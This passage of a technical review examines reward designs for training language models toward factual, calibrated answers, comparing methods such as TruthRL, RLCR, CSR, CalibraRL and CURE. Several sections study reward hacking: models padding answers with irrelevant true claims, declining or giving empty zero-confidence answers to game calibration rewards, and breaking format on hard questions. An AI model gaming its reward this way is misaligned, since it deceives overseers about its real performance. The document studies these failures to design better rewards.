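from answering, before any credit for the facts in its reasoning, so refusing pays better whenever p is below two thirds. A fifth run avoided the collapse by combining KnowRL's initial supervised stage with the learning rate given in the paper, which is a tenth of the rate in the released code. Either change alone was not enough.

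The retest of FactGRPO is the weakest of the five. It ran for 400 training steps, about a tenth of the published number, and trained only a LoRA adapter. The average reward barely moved, so the lack of improvement is weak evidence against the full method.

Short reward training can't explain everything, however. Chen and colleagues gained about ten points of precision from supervised fine-tuning, before any reward training, on both biographies and a set of general factual instructions called Alpaca-Fact. Amatya and colleagues fine-tuned on the same 3,000 examples and found no gain on either set. One reason may be the adapter. Another may be that their prompts contained only the question, and after training the model wrote its reasoning in the required format for 83% of biographies but only 60% of the Alpaca-Fact instructions.

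Amatya and colleagues reproduced FAITH's gain from PPO on two of four datasets. They left out the final corrector because its training data arrived too late. Dong and colleagues supplied the data on request and confirmed that the settings for the corrector's Llama-3 version were lost. None of the other four teams had replied when Amatya and colleagues wrote up their results, so some discrepancies between the papers and the released code remain unexplained.

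### One model and four tests

In the second stage, Amatya and colleagues applied all five methods to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, again with LoRA adapters and with one training run per method. They tested the models on 1,000 questions from SimpleQA (hard factual questions with short answers), all 817 questions from TruthfulQA (which invite common misconceptions), 495 biographies and 253 Alpaca-Fact instructions. GPT-4o graded the short answers and VeriScore checked the long ones. The F1 scores in the table count only supported claims that are relevant to the prompt. Answers count as wrong if they are neither correct nor refusals.

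| Method | SimpleQA: right / wrong / declined | TruthfulQA | Biographies: precision / F1 | Alpaca-Fact: precision / F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 34 / 154 / 812 | 41.6% | 35.1% / 0.325 | 61.8% / 0.500 |
| FLAME | 32 / 117 / 851 | 42.4% | 33.8% / 0.324 | 62.1% / 0.492 |
| FactAlign | 32 / 155 / 813 | 43.5% | 34.3% / 0.326 | 59.8% / 0.478 |
| KnowRL | 32 / 146 / 822 | 40.3% | 28.1% / 0.291 | 58.2% / 0.500 |
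| FactGRPO | 52 / 534 / 414 | 23.1% | 34.2% / 0.342 | 62.4% / 0.489 |
| FAITH | 49 / 951 / 0 | 17.0% | 37.4% / 0.036 | 10.1% / 0.012 |

The only meaningful gain that was statistically significant was in FactGRPO's F1 on biographies, 0.342 against 0.325. That gain is no longer significant if full recall requires 23 supported claims instead of 20.

FAITH has the highest precision on biographies only because it cut their average length from 274 words to 3. Supervised fine-tuning caused the drop, since its targets are short gold answers, and PPO left the length unchanged. Amatya and colleagues consider long answers a fair test because Dong and colleagues present FAITH as a general method for factuality. But Dong and colleagues define their task as answering factual questions briefly, so the result mainly shows that FAITH does not transfer to long answers. It doesn't show whether semantic entropy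 helps on the short-answer questions they designed FAITH for.

Accuracy alone misses some differences in the SimpleQA results. FactGRPO answered more questions correctly than the untrained model, but it also gave more than three times as many wrong answers because it declined half as often. FLAME cut wrong answers by about a quarter and lost only two correct ones, which a reader who cares about false statements would call an improvement.

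The shared comparison may also have been unfair to FLAME. The method depends on training a model on its own answers, but the comparison trained Llama-3.1-8B on answers written by Llama-2-70B. Those answers may have contained facts that were new to the smaller model, which is the problem FLAME is meant to avoid.

Most of the changes came from the supervised stage. For the four methods with a separate supervised stage, the preference or reward training that followed changed accuracy on short questions by at most 0.7 points. With FactGRPO, for example, 38 TruthfulQA answers went from wrong to right and 42 from right to wrong. The small effect of this later training fits the published results for UAlign and FAITH, where fine-tuning also accounted for most of the gain, but it could reflect the small training budgets. The study used one 8-billion-parameter model and one training run per method,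 so the results cannot show whether the methods are weak or the training was too short or unlucky.

### True claims about the wrong subject

About two fifths of the long answers contained true but irrelevant claims, except for FAITH's answers, which were too short. Asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, an early FactGRPO model replied that it had no information about him and then described what garden designers do. The precision term of the reward for this answer was 0.93, far more than the 0.1 available for relevance in the full reward.

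Amatya and colleagues describe this as reward hacking. Their figures show that the reward counts irrelevant facts in the model's favour, but not that training made the model write more of them. The untrained model's biographies contained an average of 1.4 supported but irrelevant claims, and FactGRPO's contained 1.1. On Alpaca-Fact, the averages were 4.0 and 4.4. With longer training, the model might have exploited the weakness more, as Meta's experiments without the relevance term suggest.

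The share of irrelevant claims is uncertain. A manual check found that the language model used to judge relevance was right about 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed. Many of the removed claims may therefore belong in the answer.

### How much depends on the check

The source of evidence affected the scores more than the method did. When Amatya and colleagues checked the biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, the untrained model's precision fell from 35.1% to 14.0%. With web search, the models that wrote full biographies differed by at most seven points. The ranking also changed: FactGRPO scored slightly below the untrained model with web search but significantly above it with Wikipedia.

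Much of that fall comes from information missing from the encyclopedia articles, which supported only two fifths of the claims that web search had supported. Huang and Chen had found that replacing Google with Wikipedia made little difference to their evaluation, with correlations of 0.93 for the number of supported claims and 0.82 for unsupported ones. The two findings are compatible because Huang and Chen searched all of Wikipedia instead of a single article, and because a high correlation does not rule out a large drop in every score. In the retest of FactAlign's released model, searching all of Wikipedia gave a gain of 3.1 points, close to the 2.7 with web search. Comparisons between models can therefore stay similar when a change of source alters the scores.

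The claim extractor and the judge also matter. Two runs of the claim extractor on the same answers produced identical lists of claims less than half the time. Replacing GPT-4o with another judge changed up to a third of the grades on TruthfulQA, although FactGRPO and FAITH still showed large losses.

To measure the check's accuracy, two of the paper's authors independently labelled 300 claims using up to ten search results for each, without seeing the automatic verdicts. Where they agreed with each other, VeriScore was right on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected, so about a third of the rejected claims did have support in the search results. True claims for which the search found nothing don't count as errors here, because the annotators also labelled them unsupported.

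The audit is small, and the task was hard for people as well. The two annotators agreed on 78% of the claims, and both judged that 24 of the 300 were not claims.

### What false rejections do to a reward

The audit shows how often a rejection is wrong. A policy's reward depends on a related number, the chance that the check rejects a supported claim. The untrained model's biographies give a rough estimate. They contained 27.6 claims on average, of which VeriScore accepted 12.0 and rejected 15.6. If 97% of the accepted claims and 35% of the rejected ones really had support, there were

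0.97 × 12.0 + 0.35 × 15.6 ≈ 17.1

supported claims, and the check rejected 5.5 of them, or 32%. It accepted about 3% of the unsupported claims. The same calculation for Alpaca-Fact gives a false rejection rate of 15%. These are estimates, since the audit sampled accepted and rejected claims in equal numbers and the percentages cover only claims on which the annotators agreed.

A reward for precision can tolerate such errors if they are random. With the rates for biographies, an answer whose true supported share is P receives an average score of

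0.03·P₀ + 0.68·P, where P₀ = 1 − P

Raising P from 0.8 to 1 therefore raises the average score from 0.55 to 0.68, about two thirds of the increase an error-free check would give. Single comparisons are less reliable. If one answer has ten supported claims and another has eight supported and two unsupported, the check will give the worse answer the higher score about 18% of the time, and DPO would then train the policy to prefer it.

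The errors are probably also systematic, because a search is more likely to miss an obscure fact than a famous one. A policy trained on precision can then get a higher reward by stating facts that are easy to find, even if it would be just as accurate on obscure ones.

A reward that requires support for every claim magnifies the problem, because one false rejection makes the whole answer fail. If the errors are independent, an entirely true answer with n claims passes with probability (1 − m)ⁿ, where m is the false rejection rate.

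| Claims in a true answer | Passes if m = 32% | Passes if m = 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 85% |
| 5 | 15% | 44% |
| 10 | 2% | 20% |
| 28 | 0.002% | 1% |

At the higher rate, such a reward can give a guess a higher expected reward than a correct answer. An answer with a single claim that has a 25% chance of being true passes about 19% of the time, more often than an answer with five true claims. In GRPO with eight answers per question, if every answer contains ten true claims, all eight fail in 84% of groups and the policy gets no signal. In the other groups, the reward is higher for one or two answers that are no more accurate than the rest. False rejections may therefore have contributed to the loss of coverage when Wang, Yang and colleagues required support for every sentence, although short answers would have an advantage even under a perfect check.

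Binary RAR, the all-or-nothing reward from Chen, Asai and colleagues, avoids part of this problem because it penalises only contradictions, so a failed search does not lower the reward. The audit did not test this kind of check, but it must be very accurate for long answers. If it wrongly found a contradiction in 1% of true claims, an entirely true answer with 28 claims would pass 75% of the time. If it did so in 5% of true claims, the answer would pass 24% of the time.

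## Rewarding confidence that matches correctness

A reward can favour guessing even when the check behind it is always correct. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A model with probability p of being right expects p points from answering and none from declining, so guessing is the better choice whenever p is above zero. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that such scoring is why hallucinations persist after training, much as students bluff in exams that don't deduct marks for wrong answers. They asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for declining.

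An entropy penalty does not remove this incentive, because a model can avoid the penalty by repeating one guess. The alternative is to penalise the gap between confidence and correctness, so that the penalty for a wrong answer grows with the model's confidence.

### The confidence at which answering pays

The simplest version gives declining its own reward. If a right answer earns a, a wrong one −b and declining d, answering has the higher expected reward when

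p·a − (1 − p)·b > d, which means p > (b + d)/(a + b)

KnowRL, for example, gives +2 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and +1 for a refusal. With these rewards, answering has a higher expected reward than refusing only when the chance of being correct is above two-thirds, which is why refusing was so attractive. The table lists these rewards alongside other values.

| Right | Wrong | Declining | Answering pays above |
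|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | 67% |
| 1 | −3 | 0 | 75% |
| 1 | −9 | 0 | 90% |

The two rewards with a 50% threshold differ only in scale, and GRPO turns them into identical advantages when it divides by the standard deviation.

Kalai and colleagues propose setting the threshold at any level t by deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. (They print a penalty of 2 for a 75% threshold, but their formula gives 3.) They also propose stating the threshold in every question. If it is hidden, no single model is best, because harsher penalties favour more cautious models.

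Their proposal concerns tests, but the same arithmetic applies to a training reward, and the policy does not need an estimate of p. Suppose that in ten samples the policy declines four times, answers correctly twice and answers wrongly four times. If a correct answer earns +1, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −1, the six attempts average −0.33. Declining scores higher than that average, so GRPO makes it more likely. GRPO reinforces the two correct answers even more, but learning them helps little on a new question, whereas a habit of declining that kind of question may carry over.

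### What TruthRL gains and gives up

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) used these three rewards in *TruthRL*. They trained on CRAG, a set of factual questions for testing systems that retrieve documents, and tested on CRAG and three other question sets. A 70-billion-parameter model graded the answers against reference answers. The table gives average percentages for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. R-Tuning here means fine-tuning the model to decline every training question it failed in all 256 attempts.

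| Training | With retrieval: right / wrong / declined | Without retrieval: right / wrong / declined |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7 / 54.1 / 8.2 | 32.1 / 53.1 / 14.8 |
| R-Tuning | 40.1 / 48.8 / 11.1 | 19.9 / 33.5 / 46.6 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 52.2 / 47.7 / 0.1 | 36.7 / 63.3 / 0.0 |
| TruthRL | 44.4 / 18.8 / 36.8 | 31.0 / 20.5 / 48.5 |

As the guessing argument implies, the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward stopped declining to answer, and without retrieval it gave more wrong answers than before training. TruthRL reports 28.9% fewer hallucinations and 21.1% more truthfulness, which are percentage-point differences from the right-or-wrong reward, measured with retrieval. Correct answers fell by 7.8 points in the same comparison. The truthfulness score favours TruthRL because it is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, which is also the average of the method's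 own reward. Still, most readers would accept losing 8 correct answers in a hundred to avoid 29 false ones.

Wei and colleagues also tested whether an uncertainty estimate would improve the reward. They gave the model +1 for declining any question it had failed in all 256 attempts before training. Average truthfulness fell slightly, from 25.6 to 23.2. This estimate, fixed before training, added nothing to a reward that already scored every sample for correctness during training.

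The choice of checker mattered much more. When string matching replaced the judge, the model declined about 96% of CRAG questions and got practically none right. The threshold formula explains why, since answering beats declining only when p(1 − m) exceeds one half, where p is the probability that the answer is correct and m is the share of correct answers the checker wrongly rejects. Once m reaches 50%, answering no longer beats declining, even for a model that is always right.

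### Why the Brier score favours honesty

A reward with a single threshold trains the model only to judge whether its confidence is above or below that threshold. A doctor and a quiz player need different thresholds, but both could use a stated probability, provided that training rewards the model for reporting its actual confidence.

A scoring rule turns a stated confidence q and an outcome c, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, into a penalty. The rule is proper if the expected penalty is lowest when q equals the true probability p. The Brier score, (q − c)², is proper. Its expected value is

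p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term does not depend on q, and the squared gap is zero only at q = p. If a model has a 60% chance of being right, stating 0.6 gives an expected penalty of 0.24, and stating 1.0 gives 0.40. The square is essential because with the plain distance |q − c|, the expected penalty is p + q(1 − 2p), which is lowest at q = 1 whenever p is above one half. Zou and colleagues' linear confidence reward has the same flaw.

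Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the Brier score from the usual reward for correctness. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards:

R = c − (q − c)²

When a model states the true probability p that its answer is right, its average reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the model earns the most by giving its most probable answer and stating the probability that it is right. If the model's information makes Lyon 60% likely as a scientist's birthplace and Grenoble 30%, answering "Lyon" with a stated confidence of 0.6 earns 0.36 on average, and answering "Grenoble" with 0.3 earns 0.09. Answering "Lyon" with a stated confidence of 1.0 earns 0.20 on average.

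A policy trained with RLCR can also learn from a confident error when a correctness reward provides no signal. If all eight sampled answers name Lyon when the scientist was born in Grenoble, a correctness reward scores them alike. Under RLCR, an answer with a stated confidence of 0.9 receives a reward of −0.81, and one with 0.5 receives −0.25. The policy learns to state lower confidence in Lyon even though it never sampled Grenoble.

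On any single question, the reward pushes q towards 0 or 1 because the answer is either right or wrong. Intermediate values arise because the model cannot fully distinguish the questions it will get right from those it will get wrong. For a group of questions it cannot distinguish, the best single value of q is the share it gets right.

### RLCR's accuracy and calibration

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. Each question came with eight paragraphs, which by design included both, one or neither of the two needed to answer it. The model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and its confidence. The table reports accuracy and expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across ten bins of answers sorted by confidence, where zero is perfect.

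| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy / calibration error | Six other datasets: accuracy / calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% / 0.53 | 53.3% / 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% / 0.37 | 53.9% / 0.46 |
| Correctness only, with a separate confidence classifier | 63.0% / 0.07 | 53.9% / 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% / 0.03 | 56.2% / 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR nearly eliminated calibration error but lowered accuracy by about one point. In mathematics, accuracy was almost equal with RLCR and the correctness reward, but calibration error was 0.10 with RLCR and 0.26 with the correctness reward. The model trained only for correctness nearly always stated a confidence between 0.9 and 1.0, and on the six other datasets it was worse calibrated than before training. The separate classifier performed almost as well as RLCR, but it is a second model of the same size.

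Most of the improvement came from the reward. Asking the correctness-trained model to analyse its own uncertainty lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. RLCR without the written analysis reached 0.09. The gain also depends on the model. With Qwen3-8B, calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.23 with RLCR and 0.36 with the correctness reward.

RLCR does not reduce how often the model gives false answers. The model still answers every question, and 38% of its HotpotQA answers are wrong. RLCR helps only when a user or program acts on the stated confidence, for example by hiding answers below 70%. That filter would be unreliable on unfamiliar datasets, where stated confidence and accuracy still differed by 21 points on average. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question.

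### When a deliberately wrong answer pays

The Brier penalty needs the right weight. With weight λ, the reward is

R = c − λ(q − c)²

An honest answer scores p − λp(1 − p) on average. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero scores 0, because the stated confidence matches the outcome. The deliberately wrong answer therefore scores higher when the honest average is negative, which happens when λ(1 − p) exceeds 1. This never happens at λ = 1. At λ = 2 it happens on every question the model has less than a 50% chance of getting right, and at λ = 4 the threshold is 75%.

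Without the correctness term, a model that reports its true probability of being correct, p, gets an expected reward of −λp(1 − p), which is negative for any uncertain answer. When Damani and colleagues trained a model without this term, its accuracy fell to zero. The model was still perfectly calibrated, because it gave empty or trivial answers with zero confidence.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, a study from July 2026, call this confidence reward hacking and describe the rewards that rule it out. They write a reward as two functions of the stated confidence, f(q) for right answers and g(q) for wrong ones. The reward is non-hackable if it meets three conditions:

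- f rises with confidence and g falls;
- stating the true probability gives the highest expected reward;
- the expected reward of an honest model rises with its chance of being right.

RLCR with λ > 1 breaks only the last condition. When honesty is optimal, the honest model's expected reward grows at the rate f(p) − g(p). Since f rises and g falls, this gap is smallest at zero confidence, so it is enough to check that f(0) is at least g(0). This means that a right answer given with no confidence must receive at least as much reward as a wrong one. For the weighted Brier reward, f(0) = 1 − λ and g(0) = 0, so only weights up to 1 meet the condition. The logarithmic score, another proper rule, penalises a right answer by −ln q, which has no upper limit as q approaches zero, so adding one point for correctness can't make the rule meet the condition.

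Tan and colleagues also show that averaging Kalai and colleagues' penalties over many thresholds produces a non-hackable reward. RLCR is the average in which threshold t has weight 2(1 − t). Stating a confidence of 0.7 is equivalent to answering under every threshold below 70% and declining under the rest. For a right answer with stated confidence q, RLCR's reward is the sum of the weights of all thresholds below q, which is 1 − (1 − q)².

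### Hacking in practice

Damani and colleagues saw the logarithmic score fail only in a toy task with five options, where accuracy fell to zero, compared with 34.4% under the Brier score. On HotpotQA, accuracy under the logarithmic score still reached 59.5%. Tan and colleagues, however, found reward hacking on ordinary question sets. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on easy, medium and hard questions, in percent. BigMath and DeepMath are sets of mathematics problems.

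| Reward | HotpotQA, some paragraphs removed | DeepMath | BigMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7 / 42.5 / 21.0 | 53.1 / 39.4 / 41.9 | 95.4 / 75.5 / 32.3 |
| Correctness and Brier, λ = 1 | 63.2 / 41.8 / 20.3 | 51.1 / 38.0 / 39.8 | 95.3 / 74.8 / 31.2 |
| Correctness and Brier, λ = 2 | 53.0 / 23.2 / 9.6 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 95.3 / 75.2 / 31.9 |
| Correctness and logarithmic score | 20.2 / 6.2 / 2.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 93.9 / 69.8 / 27.5 |

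On HotpotQA with λ = 2, the model gave about a sixth fewer correct answers to easy questions and less than half as many to hard ones, as expected if it gives up when it is unlikely to be right. On DeepMath it gave up entirely. On BigMath it did not hack the reward, although it got only a third of the hard problems right. The formula for the best policy therefore can't be used to predict whether training will reach that policy.

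Whether such hacking increases hallucination depends on what the model writes. Tan and colleagues report answers such as "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, which count as wrong but are not false statements. The weighted Brier reward then works like a reward for abstention with a threshold of 1 − 1/λ, so λ = 2 gives the same 50% threshold as TruthRL. Their results for a small version of Google's Gemma 4 on the modified HotpotQA fit this reading. As λ rose from 1 to 2, accuracy fell from 41.9% to 29.8%, but the share of questions declined rose from 2% to 43% by one judge's count, so the share of false answers fell from about 56% to 27%.

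A developer should still not use λ = 2 as a substitute for TruthRL. A model that invents a city and reports zero confidence earns the same as one that answers "Unknown", so the reward doesn't favour the honest wording. A policy that starts below the threshold on most questions may also stop attempting them before it learns to solve them, as happened on DeepMath.

### Measuring confidence by agreement

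A model's stated confidence is itself generated text. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, May 2026) reports that a Llama model trained with RLCR stated different confidences in different responses that gave the same answer. The paper's method, CSR, measures how far the sampled answers agree in meaning instead of asking the model for a number. It trains the policy so that agreement signals correctness.

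Let s be the share of the other samples that agree with an answer. The reward is

R = c + λ·[c·s + (1 − c)(1 − s)]

Agreement raises the reward for a right answer and lowers it for a wrong one. The next table applies the formula, with λ = 1, to ten answers about a scientist's birthplace.

| Answer | Agreement s | Reward if Lyon is right | Reward if Grenoble is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyon, six times | 0.56 | 1.56 | 0.44 |
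| Grenoble, three times | 0.22 | 0.78 | 1.22 |
| Dijon, once | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

EMPO, which rewards only agreement, would give "Lyon" a reward of 0.6 in both cases. Under CSR, a false "Lyon" gets the lowest reward of the three because it is the most common answer.

The difference grows when training repeats. In the earlier example of sharpening, three rounds of majority voting cut the right answer's probability from 35% to 4%. With CSR's reward and the same assumptions, it rises to 84%. A plain correctness reward would raise it to 92%, so the gold answer is what stops the policy from sharpening on the error. The agreement term instead spreads out the remaining errors. If nine samples are "Lyon", one is "Dijon" and both answers are wrong, a correctness reward gives all ten the same score. CSR with λ = 1 gives each "Lyon" 0.11 and "Dijon" 1.00, which breaks up the confident error so that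 semantic entropy can detect it. If all ten are "Lyon", each gets a reward of 0 and the policy learns nothing.

Yu and colleagues increase λ during training until it exceeds the weight on correctness, so a wrong answer can earn more than a right one. A right answer with agreement s earns 1 + λs, and a wrong answer that no other sample shares earns λ. The wrong answer earns more when λ(1 − s) exceeds 1, the same condition as for the Brier reward with s in place of p. At λ = 1.5, this would affect right answers that fewer than a third of the other samples share. The gradual increase is meant to delay the higher weight until right answers are common.

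They trained three models on 10,000 HotpotQA questions and tested them on HotpotQA and three other datasets. For CSR and the untrained models, confidence is e^(−SE), where SE is the semantic entropy. This is 1 when all the samples agree and 0.41 in the example with ten birthplaces. For RLCR, confidence is the number the model outputs as its confidence in the answer. The ranking score is the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one.

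| Model | Calibration error: untrained / RLCR / CSR | Ranking score: untrained / RLCR / CSR |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.173 / 0.163 / 0.108 | 0.747 / 0.702 / 0.834 |
| Qwen | 0.259 / 0.199 / 0.111 | 0.788 / 0.703 / 0.868 |
| Mistral | 0.201 / 0.184 / 0.130 | 0.743 / 0.675 / 0.805 |

CSR was better on both measures for all three models. Part of its lead over RLCR may come from how each measures confidence, since agreement among samples ranked answers better than RLCR's stated confidence did, even when the samples came from untrained models. Measuring agreement also requires several samples for every user question. Like RLCR, CSR changes the confidence attached to errors more than the number of errors, and average accuracy stayed within 1.5 points of the untrained model's in all three cases.

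The same tests included Rewarding Doubt, an earlier method that scores stated confidence without rewarding correctness. On Mistral, its calibration error of 0.133 nearly matched CSR's, but training lowered average accuracy from 42.9% to 29.1%. The analysis of hackable rewards would predict such a loss.

### CalibraRL

CSR leaves the decision to decline to whoever reads the confidence. In October 2026, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CalibraRL*, built that decision into the reward for models that answer from retrieved documents. Their measure of confidence, q, is the average probability that the model gave to the tokens of its answer. An attempted answer earns

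R = 2c − 1 − 0.5·(q − c)²

This reward is TruthRL's +1 or −1 minus a Brier penalty. A wrong answer scores −1.13 at a confidence of 0.5 and −1.41 at 0.9, while a right one scores 0.88 and 0.995. Higher token probability therefore raises the reward only when the answer is correct, whereas RENT rewards low token entropy in any answer. A wrong answer scores at most −1, so lowering its confidence to zero does not make it worth giving. However, the proof that the Brier score rewards honesty does not apply directly, because the policy does not choose q separately from the answer.

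The reward for declining depends on how the other samples did. If C of the attempts at a question were right and W were wrong, and every accuracy was equally likely beforehand, the model's accuracy on that question has a Beta(C + 1, W + 1) distribution. Let u be the probability that this accuracy is below 50%. Declining then earns

R = 0.5·(2u − 1)

Declining earns 0.39 when one attempt is right and four are wrong (u = 0.89), and −0.39 when four are right and one is wrong. All samples that decline a question receive the same value, but this value does not cancel in GRPO because samples that attempt an answer don't receive it.

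The next table gives average percentages over Natural Questions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA, calculated from the published scores. Every method used the same five Wikipedia passages per question.

| Training | Llama-3-8B: right / wrong / declined | Qwen2.5-7B: right / wrong / declined |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.9 / 30.7 / 36.5 | 39.4 / 35.3 / 25.4 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 53.8 / 46.1 / 0.1 | 55.3 / 44.7 / 0.0 |
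| TruthRL | 42.2 / 20.3 / 37.5 | 38.3 / 22.9 / 38.8 |
| CalibraRL | 36.0 / 14.2 / 49.8 | 40.0 / 19.2 / 40.8 |

On Qwen, CalibraRL gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones than TruthRL. On Llama, it mostly declined to answer more often. It gave 6.1 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions but also 6.2 fewer right ones, so the number of right answers minus wrong ones did not improve.

Removing either the confidence penalty or the adaptive reward for declining to answer lowered CalibraRL's precision (the share of attempted answers that were right) by 0.7 to 1.6 points. Removing both would leave TruthRL's reward, which gave precision 4 to 5 points lower than CalibraRL's. Either addition alone therefore produced most of the gain, so their effects overlap.

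Zhang and colleagues also report a 30.8% reduction in calibration error compared with the untrained models, not with TruthRL. The figure covers only the questions each model answered, so part of the reduction could come from a model declining more of the questions on which it is overconfident, without its confidence in the remaining answers becoming more accurate.

RLCR, CSR and CalibraRL all need a gold answer for every training question, and each attaches a single confidence to a short answer. In a biography with thirty claims, each claim would need its own confidence and factuality check.

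## Scoring individual claims in long answers

If 24 of a biography's 30 claims are true, a stated confidence of 80% in the whole text is accurate, but a reader can't tell from it which six claims to doubt. Semantic entropy is even less useful here, because ten sampled biographies will almost never mean exactly the same thing. Two kinds of method from 2026 score smaller pieces of an answer. In one, the model states its confidence in each claim or reasoning step. In the other, small classifiers compute a score for each claim from the model's internal activations.

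### A confidence beside each claim

Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to reason about a question and then list its claims, each with a confidence between 0 and 1, before writing an answer. A filter removes every claim below a threshold τ, which was 0.8 in the main tests, and the model turns the rest into prose. In one example they gave the model, about Chicago's Haymarket riot of 1886, the claim that police killed two strikers the day before has a confidence of 0.4 because sources disagree about the number. The claim that police killed several strikers has a confidence of 0.95, so the filter keeps only this vaguer claim.

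The CURE method has three stages, the first of which teaches the model the format. VeriScore checks the claims in sample answers, and a larger model rewrites the confidences to match: above 0.8 for supported claims, about 0.5 for inconclusive ones and near 0 for unsupported ones. GRPO then rewards claims that are relevant, checkable and consistent with the reasoning.

The second stage trains calibration with DPO. The model answers each prompt four times, and the answer with the worst Brier score becomes the rejected one. The larger model creates the preferred answer by correcting the confidences in the rejected one and leaving its claims unchanged. For example, both answers may say that a scientist was born in Lyon, one with a confidence of 0.9 and the other with 0.1. Because the claims are identical, the model learns only about confidence from the comparison.

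### What an extra claim costs

The third stage uses GRPO with a reward for factuality:

R = Σ_k (z_k − ε)

Here z_k is 1 if the check finds support for claim k and 0 if it doesn't, and ε is a fixed penalty for each claim. With ε = 0.6, a true claim adds 0.4 and a false one subtracts 0.6. This is Kang and colleagues' reward of +2 and −3 divided by five, so a claim is again worth including only if its probability p of being true is above 60%. The table shows the effect of ε on four invented answers.

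| Answer | ε = 0 | ε = 0.6 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One claim, true | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Ten claims, eight true | 8 | 2 | −2 |
| Fifty claims, forty true | 40 | 10 | −10 |
| Fifty claims, 25 true | 25 | −5 | −25 |

Without the penalty, an answer that is half false scores higher than a short and mostly accurate one. At ε = 1, no answer can score above zero, so the policy does best by making very few claims. Liu and Wang tried six values of ε from 0 to 1, and 0.6 gave the best trade-off between accuracy and recall. After training, a user can still adjust that trade-off by changing τ.

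Summing the claim scores rewards padding more than scoring the share of supported claims would. Ten trivial truths add four points however accurate the answer already is, and only the automatic checks for relevance and verifiability prevent this. An answer that fails those checks or breaks the format gets −1. On hard questions, the policy can therefore score higher by breaking the format, since ten claims with four true earn −2. Such behaviour might not show in the published accuracy, because Liu and Wang dropped test prompts for which the model repeatedly failed to produce a valid answer.

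Errors in the fact check also raise the real threshold. At the error rates that Amatya and colleagues' audit implies for VeriScore on biographies, a claim adds 0.68p + 0.03(1 − p) − 0.6 on average, which is positive only when p is above 88%. The policy would then learn to leave out many claims that are probably true.

### Why the factuality reward skips the confidence tokens

GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. If an answer contains mostly true claims, training makes all of it more likely, including the confidence score beside each claim, such as "0.95". Accurate answers tend to contain high scores, so the policy would drift towards high scores everywhere, even though confidence isn't part of the reward formula. Liu and Wang therefore mask the scores and the sentences that justify them, so the factuality reward affects only the tokens that state the claims.

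The mask can't isolate confidence completely, since the same weights produce both kinds of token. The ranking score here is for claims instead of whole answers. After the factuality stage, it rose from 0.648 to 0.667 on FactBench, a set of prompts that tend to cause hallucinations, but fell from 0.688 to 0.676 on biographies. None of the ablations removes only the mask, so its effect is unknown.

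Liu and Wang did test the obvious alternative, a single reward for correctness and calibration:

R = Σ_k [z_k + 1 − (q_k − z_k)² − ε]

where q_k is the stated confidence. About 95% of the model's confidences ended up above 0.9. The Brier score does penalise overconfidence, but only weakly compared with the other terms. If 83% of claims are true and the model gives them all the same confidence, stating 1.0 instead of 0.83 costs about 0.03 points per claim. Replacing a false claim stated at full confidence with a true one gains 2 points. Differences between sampled answers therefore depend mostly on which claims they contain, and the signal about confidence gets lost.

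The joint formula also removes the per-claim penalty. A false claim with a confidence of 0 earns 1 − ε, or 0.4 if ε is 0.6, as much as a true claim earns under the separate factuality reward. The model doesn't seem to have exploited this, because its accuracy with 16 samples per prompt was 83.9%, close to the full method's 84.4%. But its ranking score was only 0.620. Using GRPO for calibration alone did no better, at 0.602, while DPO reached 0.648. Separating the two goals was therefore not enough, and most of the difference came from comparing texts with identical claims.

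### How much the filter explains

The next table gives the percentage of claims with support after each stage. LongFact is a set of questions that call for detailed answers of several paragraphs.

| Training | FactBench | LongFact | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format stage | 78.1 | 83.7 | 49.2 |
| Calibration added | 82.5 | 89.8 | 64.7 |
| Factuality reward added | 84.4 | 90.2 | 65.9 |
| Meta's reward, as published | 77.1 | 79.4 | 47.1 |

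Calibration produced the biggest gain, and the factuality reward then added only 0.4 to 1.9 points. This is surprising because the calibration stage never compares different claims. Liu and Wang suggest that better calibration helps the model generate facts. A simpler explanation is that calibration lowers the confidence of false claims, so the filter's 0.8 threshold removes more of them.

CURE's 19-point lead over Meta's reward on biographies in the table may come entirely from differences in the test set or the checker. Liu and Wang took Meta's scores from the original paper, where the untrained Llama had a precision of 25.9% on biographies, but the same model scored 45.7% in their own tests. Each method improved on its own baseline by about 20 points.

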